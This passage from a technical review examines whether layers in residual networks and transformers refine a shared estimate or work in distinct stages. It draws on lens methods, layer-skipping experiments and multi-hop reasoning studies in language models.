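Counting paths, as Veit and colleagues did, explains why an image network survives the loss of a layer, but not how the remaining layers cope with the altered input. If every layer built a new representation from the one before, a missing layer should leave the next with input that it could not use. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that neighbouring layers work on the same features instead. The first block in a group makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the later blocks improve the estimate without changing what the feature stands for. (A block is a few layers with one bypass connection around them.)

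This proposal still includes stages. Greff and colleagues expected a new level of abstraction at the few points where the image networks of the time changed the size of the representation, with refinement in between. A transformer's residual stream stays the same size throughout, so nothing in the architecture marks where one level would end and another begin.

Greff's team also made the idea testable. Let a(k) be the value of a feature after block k of a group, and let A be the value it approaches. If the blocks all estimate the same feature, the difference a(k) − A should average zero over many inputs. On 5,000 images, a 50-layer residual network roughly met this condition in the first three of its four groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last group, the early estimates were too low on average.

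The test is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows A, so the natural substitute is the group's own final output. But then a network that added an unrelated random amount at every block, with an average of zero, would also pass. Its difference from the final output would average zero, and the spread would shrink with each block because fewer random steps remained.

### Moving against the gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, replaced the unknown target with the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Write ℒ(h) for the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to the state h. Block i adds a contribution F(i) to its input h(i). If the contribution is small, then

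ℒ(h(i) + F(i)) ≈ ℒ(h(i)) + F(i) · ∇ℒ(h(i))

The gradient ∇ℒ(h(i)) gives the rate at which the loss rises with each entry of the state. The dot product is negative when the contribution points against the gradient, and the loss then falls. Repeating the step for every block from i onwards gives

ℒ(final state) ≈ ℒ(h(i)) + the sum of F(j) · ∇ℒ(h(j)) over all blocks j from i to the last

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it encourages each block to make its own term negative.

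The approximation is accurate only for small steps. Suppose the right value is 8, the state is 7 and the loss is half the squared error, so the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is −1. If a block adds 0.1, the formula predicts a loss of 0.4, close to the true value of 0.405. A block that adds 3 also moves against the gradient, but it overshoots to 10 and raises the loss to 2.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each block's contribution and the gradient in four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The similarity was negative for every block and most negative for the later ones. In two of the networks, the first block added a vector up to twice as long as its input, while later blocks made much smaller changes. Removing the first block ruined the predictions, but removing a later block usually had little effect. The researchers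 concluded that early blocks tend to build representations and later blocks refine them. In the other two networks, extra layers that resized the representation also built most of it.

If the last block refines an estimate, running it again should help. The team ran the last block of a 110-layer network for 20 extra steps. The activations exploded until the team scaled down the block's output. With scaling, the loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001 on the training images but rose on the test images. Accuracy on borderline test images, where a small change in probability would flip the answer, rose from 43 to 53 per cent. There were only about 51 such images, so the gain is roughly five images.

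They also tried making the later blocks of each stage share one set of weights during training. This worked badly until they gave each repetition its own normalisation settings. The network then misclassified 6.62 per cent of test images, compared with 6.13 per cent for an unshared network with three times as many parameters and 6.99 per cent for a shallower unshared network of about the same size. Repeating one operation could therefore largely replace the separate later blocks, as long as some of its settings depended on the step.

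*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports the same gradient measurement for a language model, Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the cosine similarity between the layer's contribution and the gradient was negative at least 95 per cent of the time, though its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. Each vector covers a whole text and has more than eight million entries. Only one in twenty pairs of random vectors that long would have a cosine similarity below −0.0006, so the alignment is far from chance. But even at 0.05, only 0.25 per cent of a contribution's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could include information that later layers need but that does not yet affect the prediction.

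Even perfect alignment with the negative gradient would not distinguish refinement from a pipeline. In the three-system example, every step of every system adds a positive amount while the state is below 8, so every step moves against the gradient of the squared error. Training reinforces any contribution that lowers the loss, whatever computation produces it.

### Reading the prediction at each layer

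In a language model, the logit lens makes ℒ(h) measurable by converting h into a prediction as if the later layers added nothing. When the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, the predictions it extracted from GPT-2 approached the final output more or less steadily from layer to layer.

Zero is an arbitrary choice, however. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the output matrix may depend on that vector, and leaving it out distorts the reading. Layers may also represent the same information in different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer ℓ:

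TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The vector stands in for the average of the missing contributions, and the matrix maps the layer's representation to the last layer's. Researchers freeze the model and train A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the right answer, the lens is unlikely to learn information that the model lacks.

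The correction can be large. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability, over a large sample of text, as the final layer does. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's averages differ from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, the smallest and largest Pythia models in the test, differ by only 0.0068 bits. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returns the token the model has just read at more than half of the layers.

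The tuned lens has much less bias, and its predictions have lower perplexity, meaning they give more probability to the token that comes next. Perplexity also tends to fall from each layer to the next, which is good evidence that the readable prediction improves with depth. An intervention suggests that the lens reads something the model uses. In Pythia 410M, the researchers erased individual directions from the state after layer 18, and the directions whose erasure most changed the lens's predictions also tended to be those that most changed the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

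A lens trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. This fits the claim that neighbouring layers preserve the identity of features, although the representation drifts more between layers that are farther apart.

#### Steady improvement from separate jobs

A steadily improving prediction does not show that the layers do similar work. Suppose a model must choose among eight tokens, and three yes-or-no facts determine the answer. One layer computes whether the word is plural, another whether it is a noun, and a third whether it is formal. Each writes its result into its own part of the residual stream.

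Before any of these layers runs, a good lens gives the right token a probability of 1/8. Each layer doubles that probability, to 1/4, 1/2 and then 1, and the divergence from the final output falls by one bit per layer, from 3 bits to 0. The improvement is steady, even though the three layers do different jobs and none of them uses an earlier estimate. This still counts as iterative refinement, so a lens curve that supports refinement is no evidence against specialised layers.

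### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to examine early predictions. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top prediction after every layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 per cent of top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with only about a third in the final output.

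Most early predictions change by the final layer. In Pythia 6.9B, this happens to about 80 per cent of first-layer predictions that are among the ten most common tokens, and to nearly all of those outside the top thousand. (The paper gives the overall rate as 60 to 80 per cent in one place and more than 80 per cent in another.) Gupta and colleagues call this guess-then-refine. In their account, the early layers have little context, so the best guess is a common word, and later layers replace it with one that fits the context.

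The depth at which the eventual prediction first emerges depends on the kind of token. These are approximate averages for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Token that the model finally predicts | Layer where it first emerges |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Third token of a three-token fact | 12 |
| Fact that fits in one token | 15 |
| Second token of a three-token fact | 20 |
| Adjective, verb or noun | 20 |
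| First token of a three-token fact | 27 |

The facts are answers such as "New York City", and the figures cover only questions the model answered correctly. Once the first token is in place, the rest of the name is easier to predict. The first token of a multi-token answer took more layers to predict than a single-token answer when the model recalled the correct fact, but not when it recalled a wrong one.

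The result for determiners needs more caution. If the lens returns the same very common word at layer 1 for almost every passage, it will be right at layer 1 whenever that word is the answer, even if the model has not yet computed anything specific to the passage. The researchers found the same order when they recorded the last time each token reached the top, but a correct default can stay at the top from layer 1, so it would count as early on this measure too. The gap between the tokens of a fact is harder to explain this way, because names are rarer.

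It is also unclear whether the model's early states contain these guesses at all. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, and if a state contains almost no useful information, the best match is the model's average output, in which the most common tokens rank highest. The lens could produce that from its constant vector alone. Gupta and colleagues checked for bias and found that the lens's average probability for each token closely matched the final layer's, but an unbiased lens would produce the same match even from uninformative states. They also trained a lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but they tested only one token, and the result does not show that later layers read the guess and revise it.

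The results also depend heavily on the choice of lens. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers. Gupta's team attributes this to the logit lens's failure to decode those layers, which is plausible given its poor record elsewhere.

One of their experiments doesn't use the lens. They gave Pythia 6.9B a multiple-choice question with the options A to D and, at a chosen layer, replaced the final token's state with the state from a different question, whose answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it at a late one. Evidently, the layers after an early replacement can recover the right set of options from the rest of the prompt, while the layers after a late replacement cannot or do not.

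The tuned lens shows a matching pattern. The valid options rise to the top of the predictions in the first half of the model, and the model chooses among them afterwards. In three of the four models, the lens also predicted roughly where the replacement began to change the answer, but it failed to do so in Llama 3 8B. This sequence fits guess-then-refine, but it fits a stage account just as well, because finding the options and choosing between them are different tasks.

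### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) give a more exact case of refinement in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. They propose that each attention layer carries out one step of gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network. The gradient here is of a small model's error on the examples in the prompt, whereas the gradient in Jastrzębski's argument is of the error of the whole network's output.

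Suppose that the prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i) and a query x, and that the task is to predict the y that goes with the query. A linear model predicts Wx, starting from W = 0. For a loss of half the average squared error, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ

The forward pass has nowhere obvious to store a new W. It can instead replace each y_i with the error that remains after the step, y_i − ΔW x_i, so that the next step only has to fit what is left. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single attention head without the softmax can do exactly this. Its queries and keys copy the inputs, its values carry the negated y_i, and the layer adds this amount to the y-entry of token j:

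−(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x_j)

The y-entry of the query token starts at zero and accumulates the prediction with its sign reversed.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule y = 2x, so the right answer for a query of 3 is 6. With a step size of 0.2, ΔW in the first layer is 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1. This reduces the errors on the examples to 1 and 2, and the prediction for the query becomes 3. The second layer has the same weights but receives the smaller errors, so ΔW is 0.5 and the prediction rises to 4.5. A third layer raises it to 5.25. Each layer halves the distance to 6, as System A did with its distance to 8.

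This is only a construction, so the team also trained networks on random problems of this type, mostly with ten examples of ten inputs each. A single trained layer made nearly the same predictions as one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, its weights were so close to the constructed ones that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, with its output scaled by 0.75, the error kept falling for 50 steps, as it did for gradient descent with the same scaling. Both diverged without the scaling. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect the single-layer result, by proving that one gradient step is optimal for one layer of this softmax-free attention.

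Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that speeds up learning by also transforming the inputs at every step. For a network that reused its weights, one step size and one transformation setting were enough to match this variant. A network of five separately trained layers matched it only when each layer had its own values for both. Those layers therefore seem to perform the same kind of operation with different settings, which is looser than depth recurrence. The weight comparison was also less successful, because averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss.

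The construction assumes that each token already contains both x_i and y_i, but a prompt would normally present them one after the other. The researchers trained a two-layer network on prompts in that format, and its error matched that of one step of gradient descent rather than two. Their measurements suggest that the first layer learned to copy each y_i into the token that held its x_i, and only the second layer took a gradient step. Even a network this small can therefore compute in ordered stages, with only one stage refining the estimate.

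Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that in-context learning in language models works through similar mechanisms, but their evidence comes from small transformers trained on simple regression problems. The match was weaker when they restored the softmax and normalisation of a standard transformer. None of these networks learned from ordinary text, where the inputs, targets and loss would be much less obvious. The experiments establish that training can produce layers that refine an estimate by gradient descent, but they don't establish that this happens in a model such as Llama.

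### One layer in place of six

Transformers that make predictions from tables lie between these small networks and language models. They receive rows with known labels as examples and predict the labels of new rows, so in-context learning is their whole task. Rezaei Balef and colleagues examined the iterative and specialised-component views in six of these models, using 49 datasets.

Their results show that a poor method of reading intermediate layers can hide progress. When they applied a model's original decoder (the part that turns the final state into a prediction) after each layer, performance stayed low and then jumped at some depth. When they trained a separate decoder for each layer, performance was already high in the early layers. Much of the jump therefore reflects a change in how the model represents its answer, though someone using only the original decoder could mistake it for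 the start of a prediction stage. The trained decoders can overstate early progress, because each is a small network with more than one layer of weights and may do some of the work that the model has not yet done.

The interventions gave mixed support for refinement. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late one did little, partly because the following layers compensated. Running certain layers twice slightly improved two models, TabPFN(v1) and LimiX-16M. But the models were more sensitive to swapped layers than language models are. This counts against the strongest form of recurrence, although the researchers note that a swap disturbs two layers at once and may be harder to recover from.

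They then trained three versions of a small model, nanoTabPFN, from scratch. The standard version had six layers and 3,717,514 parameters. The second had one layer and did clearly worse. The third ran one layer six times and performed almost as well as the standard version with only 750,154 parameters, about a fifth as many. Its training was no faster, at 68.8 hours compared with 62.3 for the standard version, because it still did six layers' worth of computation.

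Rezaei Balef and colleagues take this as support for the view that depth in these models mainly repeats a computation rather than providing different ones. That is a reasonable conclusion about the task, since six distinct layers gave almost no advantage at this scale. The result is weaker evidence about the six-layer network itself, because the looped model learned its own weights and two networks can reach the same accuracy through different computations. Evidence about the six trained layers would require at least a recurrent substitute that matches their intermediate states, like those that Jacobs and colleagues built for vision transformers.

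## Whether more steps of reasoning use more layers

Some questions depend on the answer to another question. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model that has not memorised the whole fact must first find John Lennon and then look up his wife. Since a forward pass has no loop, the second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first. If layers build on one another's results, a problem with more dependent steps should need more layers, and its later steps should happen in later layers.

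Evidence that later steps depend on earlier ones would support the ordering that the stage account requires. Evidence that they do not would suggest that the model spreads its refinement over the layers. It would not suggest that the layers repeat one operation, because independent steps can all be different, as they are in System C of the toy example.

### Where layers stop depending on one another

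Csordás and colleagues ran the most extensive test, on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They added the OLMo 2 family in the final NeurIPS version and kept the same main conclusions. Most of the detailed results come from running Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions.

They first measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream, ‖a(l) + m(l)‖/‖h(l)‖. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream grows as layers add to it, so a contribution of fixed length changes it less, but this growth doesn't obviously explain a sudden drop. At about the same depth, the cosine similarity between contribution and stream went from mostly negative to positive, which the researchers interpreted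 as a change from erasing features to strengthening them.

A small contribution can still be essential to a later layer, so the team also tested dependence directly. They ran each prompt normally, ran it again without layer s, and compared what every later layer l added in the two runs:

‖(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h̄(l+1) − h̄(l))‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

The bar marks the run with the missing layer. A score of 0 means that layer l added exactly what it normally adds. In the toy example, skipping step 1 of System C leaves every later step with a score of 0. Skipping step 1 of System B leaves step 2 with nothing to multiply, so step 2 adds 0 instead of 2 and scores 1. Step 2 of System A also scores 1, because it adds 4 instead of 2 to make up for the missing step. A low score is therefore evidence against both building on an earlier result and correcting an error. A high score shows that one layer's work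 depends on another's, but it doesn't show which of the two the later layer is doing.

Csordás's team took the highest score over all tokens and prompts, in case a deep layer matters only rarely. Low scores are more convincing under this method because high ones are easier to obtain. Skipping a layer changed the later layers' contributions considerably if it was in the first half of the model, but little if it was in the second. Yet the second-half layers affected the model's output about as much as the others. The researchers concluded that these layers do important but mostly independent work on the current prediction.

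*Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* uses this weak dependence to run pairs of consecutive layers in parallel, so that neither layer in a pair receives the other's output. Without retraining, this lowered the average benchmark accuracy of Llama 2 7B by only 1.5 per cent.

In a second version of the skipping experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on later tokens. Any effect had to reach those tokens through attention. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top, so the second half does not seem to compute intermediate results for later tokens to reuse.

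Not all models divide at the midpoint. Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers, and its early layers appear to collect information without building on each other's results from earlier tokens. It starts combining information across tokens only at around layer 40. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that skipping late layers has weak effects in most protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids, but in ESM3 the layers with the weakest effects are mainly the earliest.

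The Llama layers are not entirely independent either. The team also removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread any further. In a few pairs of layers, some far apart, the earlier layer had a strong direct effect on the later one. These pairs may include induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding what followed it last time. So the models do contain mechanisms that span several layers, but it is not yet clear whether longer problems use more of them.

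### Harder problems, roughly the same layers

Csordás and colleagues used residual erasure to measure how deep into the network a model still needs each part of a problem. They replaced one token's vector at one layer with the average vector for that layer, and recorded the largest change in the model's probabilities across the answer tokens. Once the change is close to zero, the remaining layers no longer need anything from that token. If a model computes an arithmetic expression in steps, erasing the numbers for the last step should still affect the answer at layers where erasing the numbers for the first step no longer does.

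In the arithmetic examples from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the tokens were about equally important until the middle of the network and mattered very little after that, whichever step they belonged to. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, although the second half of the network again had little effect. In the Qwen 3 models, the tokens mattered until deeper layers, but those from later steps did not matter for longer than those from earlier steps. These are individual examples, so the researchers also devised a measure that they could average over many problems.

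Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance e(l):

d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

A layer's importance is how much skipping it affects later tokens, measured either in the later layers or in the output. For a four-layer model with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10, or 2. With the importances reversed, it is 3. The team calculated the score for 20 random examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of complex maths problems, and for 20 at each number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions chain together a known number of facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

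This counts against the idea that models postpone the later steps of a problem to much deeper layers, but the score mostly misses work that a layer does for the prediction at its own position, and the last step of a question might well take place there. Suppose the model looks up Lennon's wife in layer 50 while processing the final "is". If the experimenter skips layer 50 only at earlier words, the lookup runs normally. If the skip includes "is", the measurement starts only at the next token, when the first word of the answer is already in the text.

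Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used measures that do include the current position. They defined a model's effective depth as the layer where it switches from building features to refining a prediction. They located that layer in three ways: where the average cosine similarity turns positive, where the logit lens's divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3. They tested the models on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 (a high-school maths contest). These are the results for three of their twelve models.

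| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers) | Cosine similarity | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | Divergence | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| | Token overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (64 layers) | Cosine similarity | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | Divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| | Token overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B (28 layers) | Cosine similarity | 17 | 16 | 17 |
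| | Divergence | 20 | 1 | 24 |
| | Token overlap | 23 | 23 | 24 |

Difficulty has little consistent effect on where the boundary falls. The choice of measure matters much more, moving the boundary in Qwen 2.5 32B by up to 18 layers on the same task. The value of 1 in the last model shows how unreliable a threshold can be, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. In their tests, models that write out long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth than the corresponding base models, so they attribute the better reasoning to the longer text.

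Difficulty is also an imperfect stand-in for the number of dependent steps. A contest problem is hard because the whole solution is long, but a model that writes out its solution may need only a short computation for each token. Many of those tokens are easy, such as "the" or an equals sign, so averaging over all of them could hide extra depth at the few tokens where the model must combine several results.

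### One fact found through another

Two-hop questions allow a more direct test, because the intermediate answer is a known name that researchers can look for inside the model. For *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata. For each of six models, they removed the questions that the model could answer by a shortcut. One example is "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon. If a model completed "The spouse of *Imagine* is" or "The spouse of the performer is" with Yoko Ono, they left the question out, because the model might not need to find Lennon.

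Biran and colleagues read the hidden vectors with a method called Patchscopes, which copies a vector from one prompt into another. The second prompt contains several names with short descriptions and leads the model to name and describe whatever the vector encodes. They looked for the intermediate name, called the bridge entity, at the last token of the source entity ("Imagine"), and for the answer at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer where each first became readable, in questions the model answered correctly.

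| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On average, the bridge entity appeared before the answer in every model, as serial composition predicts. With this method, the team found the bridge entity in only 46 to 75 per cent of these questions and the answer in 71 to 86 per cent, so the two averages cover somewhat different sets of questions. They also found evidence of the link between the two hops. Using Patchscopes, direct readings of each layer's contributions, and a test that blocked attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time, they detected relevant information passing to the last token in 78 to 97 per cent of the correctly answered questions.

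These results may be compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, because a model could complete both hops in its first half and use the second half to turn the result into a next-token prediction. The answer becomes readable around the midpoint or earlier, at layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. In the same model, MLP contributions that by themselves favour the predicted token first appear at layer 68 on average, which fits this explanation.

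#### When the second hop comes too late

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. In four of the six models, the bridge entity became readable later than it did in questions the model answered correctly. They suspected that by the time the model had identified the entity, the remaining layers no longer held the fact needed for the second hop.

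Back-patching tests this by taking the vector at one token from a later layer, putting it back in at an earlier layer, and letting the run continue. Depending on the model and the token's position, between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers became correct with at least one pair of layers. A 32-layer model offers nearly 500 pairs, so luck may account for some of the successes. Back-patching is not yet a practical way to improve a model, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

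Back-patching also makes two changes at once, giving the vector access to the knowledge in earlier layers and sending it through more layers in total. If the late layers lack the facts needed for the second hop, the layers are not interchangeable, which counts against depth recurrence. But a network that repeated one operation too few times would also benefit from extra steps. The success of back-patching shows that earlier layers can use states from later ones, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

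#### Composition or a direct association

Csordás and colleagues acknowledged that some mechanisms span several layers. They mention the circuits that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, including those for addition, in which low-level operations combine into a higher-level one. But they had not seen evidence of conditional composition, where a mechanism sometimes produces the answer itself and sometimes supplies another high-level mechanism with its input. Biran's questions come close to such a case. The models can name John Lennon when asked only for the performer, and they seem to use that answer as an intermediate result in the longer question. Showing that the same mechanism produces it in both cases would take a further experiment.

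Later work disagrees about how orderly the process is. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a clear sequence in the model it examines. By layer 5, the bridge entity has a high probability at the first relation in the question. In later layers, the probability of the final answer starts to rise at the second relation.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions that GPT-J, an older open model, answered correctly, and found that the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected, only with two hops. With three hops, the answer became readable at the last token at layer 5.05 on average, before the two bridge entities at 9.91 and 10.76. With four hops, the order was completely reversed, with the answer first at layer 9.47 and the first bridge entity last at 13.00. Even in Biran's data, the answer appears before the bridge entity in three of the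 four Llama models if both are read at the last token.

An intermediate name may not be readable at the last token because the model may have already used it at an earlier token. This explanation fits the three-hop results in GPT-J less well, because the answer also appears before both bridge entities at the last token of the subject, at layer 2.55 on average. The model may have learned a direct association between the subject and the answer. If so, a correct answer to a three-hop question would not show that the model took three steps, and a flat depth score for such questions would be unsurprising.

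Even with enough layers, models may also fail to compose facts because their training data lack the right examples. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) analyses a simplified setting where a model learns that A leads to B and that B leads to C. It proves that the model can go from A to C only if the training data also contain examples that lead from B to B. Without them, the model does not learn to connect B as an answer with B as the start of another question.

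Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need to recall them, but in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) it didn't make the task much easier. The test gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked when one of those other people was born. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. The models had many more layers than the task had hops, so having enough layers did not ensure that they could do it.

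### Family relations of two to ten steps

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, designed a test to avoid several of these problems. It uses short stories that each contain a chain of two to ten family relations. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must complete a sentence saying what Elizabeth is to Michael. Every answer is a single token, such as "daughter", so all the relevant computation happens in one forward pass. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each chain length.

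With the logit lens, they found little difference between short and long chains in most of the smaller models, which performed poorly on the task anyway. But in Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier for the easier stories. Hu and Csordás did not find this kind of difference.

The second experiment traced when information moves between tokens. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then ran the changed story but restored the original vector at one token and one layer. To measure how far this brought back the original answer, they compared the gap in logits between the original answer and the new one:

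recovery = (restored gap − changed gap) / (original gap − changed gap)

They counted negative recovery as 0. If the gap is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed one and 1 after the restoration, the restoration regains 3 of the 6 points lost, so recovery is a half. High recovery at the changed word means either that the other tokens have not yet received the information or that the final token will later read it directly from the changed word. High recovery at the final token means the information has already reached it.

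With longer chains, the models generally used more layers to move information between tokens, largely by starting earlier. This supports adaptive use of depth, although the original prediction was that extra steps would push the work into later layers. The earlier start may also help explain the disagreement with Csordás and colleagues. Their depth score rises when importance shifts towards later layers, so a model that starts sooner on a harder problem could have the same score or a lower one.

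Curth's team used only about 30 stories for each combination of model and length in the second experiment. They included any story where the change altered the model's answer, even if neither answer was right, so the experiment tracks how information moves rather than correct reasoning. Longer chains also contain more names and tokens, which may take more layers to process even if the model never combines the relations in sequence.

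A model can also combine family relations in parallel. It can turn "brother's son" into "nephew" before it identifies the people. If it combined neighbouring relations in pairs, a chain of eight would become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of seven. Going from two relations to ten would add only three rounds. A small increase in depth on the family task is therefore compatible with real composition. Fact lookups have to happen in order, because the model can't look up the performer's wife until it has identified the performer.

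Training also affected the results. After fine-tuning on the family task, GPT-2 and Pythia models showed clearer adaptive use of depth, especially when the training was not designed to preserve their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues saw only a marginal change when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. But when they trained small models on arithmetic from scratch, the later steps of a calculation used more depth. Ordinary transformers also used more of their layers when they were trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. This part of the study relies on four examples, but it suggests that the pattern in large language models comes partly from their training.

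### What a deeper model does with its extra layers

Deeper language models perform better, but the reason is unclear if they rarely use extra depth for extra steps of reasoning. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that depth predicted performance even after accounting for the width of the residual stream and the MLPs. The extra layers could perform new kinds of computation or divide the same computation into smaller steps.

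The team compared these possibilities using Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. The researchers concluded that the larger model is mostly a stretched version of the smaller one.

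This is the least expected result for a model that uses its last 20 layers to build on a finished 28-layer computation. But it does not count against stages, because two models that go through the same stages in the same proportions would show the same pattern. The measure could also miss a small new component. If that component accounts for 1 per cent of a vector's squared length, a map that predicts everything except that component has a relative error of only 0.1. The experiment also covers only one pair of models.

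*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* provides evidence that models use their depth more effectively when they start shallow and gain layers in the middle during training than when they are trained at full depth from the start. The weak second half is therefore not inevitable in a deep transformer, since a different training procedure can change how the model uses its later layers.

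*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers an explanation for why ordinary models still benefit from more layers. It distinguishes between layers that compose increasingly abstract features, layers that take small steps along a smooth path, and layers whose separate errors partly cancel out (ensemble averaging). If n layers make independent errors of equal variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. Near its minimum, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so the loss from these errors should halve when the number of layers doubles.

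*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports that loss in language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, and says this is "probably" due to averaging across layers with similar functions. The hedge is warranted, because small steps along a smooth path can also produce a power law. If averaging is the right explanation, the layers can't be copies of one another acting on nearly the same state, because copies would make nearly the same errors and averaging them would help very little.

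## Whether different layers perform the same operation

Averaging requires only that layers do similar work. Depth recurrence requires several of them to carry out the same operation.

The layers of the unrolled recurrent network described earlier all perform exactly the same operation. In a residual network, this means every layer adds the same function F of its input, so h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)) for every l. Liao and Poggio drew this connection between residual and recurrent networks in 2016, and *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) summarises it as an equivalence between a deep residual network with shared weights and a shallow recurrent one.

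The equivalence does not cover networks whose layers have different weights, and comparing the weights directly would not show whether the layers perform the same operation. Reordering the hidden neurons of an MLP, for example, changes its weight matrices but not its output. Researchers therefore have to compare what the layers do, and many start with the states the layers produce.

### Similar states from different functions

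Jacobs and colleagues began by computing, for every pair of layers in a vision transformer, the cosine similarity between each token's state after one layer and its state after the other. In every model they examined, the resulting matrix divided into blocks of neighbouring layers with similar states.

Some similarity between the states at neighbouring layers is automatic, because each layer only adds to the state it receives. If a layer adds a vector half as long as the state and at right angles to it, the states before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.89, whatever the layer computed.

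Recurrence can produce blocks of similar states, but similar states don't show which layers share an operation. Marques, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing*, trained language models from scratch with several patterns of weight sharing and compared their states using centred kernel alignment. When the model repeated a group of neighbouring layers before moving on to the next group, states were more similar within groups than between them, as the recurrent reading of such blocks would predict. But when it repeated each single layer before moving on, similarity was high across the whole stack, including between layers that shared no weights.

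### A recurrent copy of a vision transformer

The block-recurrent hypothesis of Jacobs and colleagues, defined earlier, is that a few repeated blocks can reproduce the network's states at every depth. Read literally, the definition allows a different set of blocks for each depth. The experiment was stricter because it used one set to reproduce the states at all depths.

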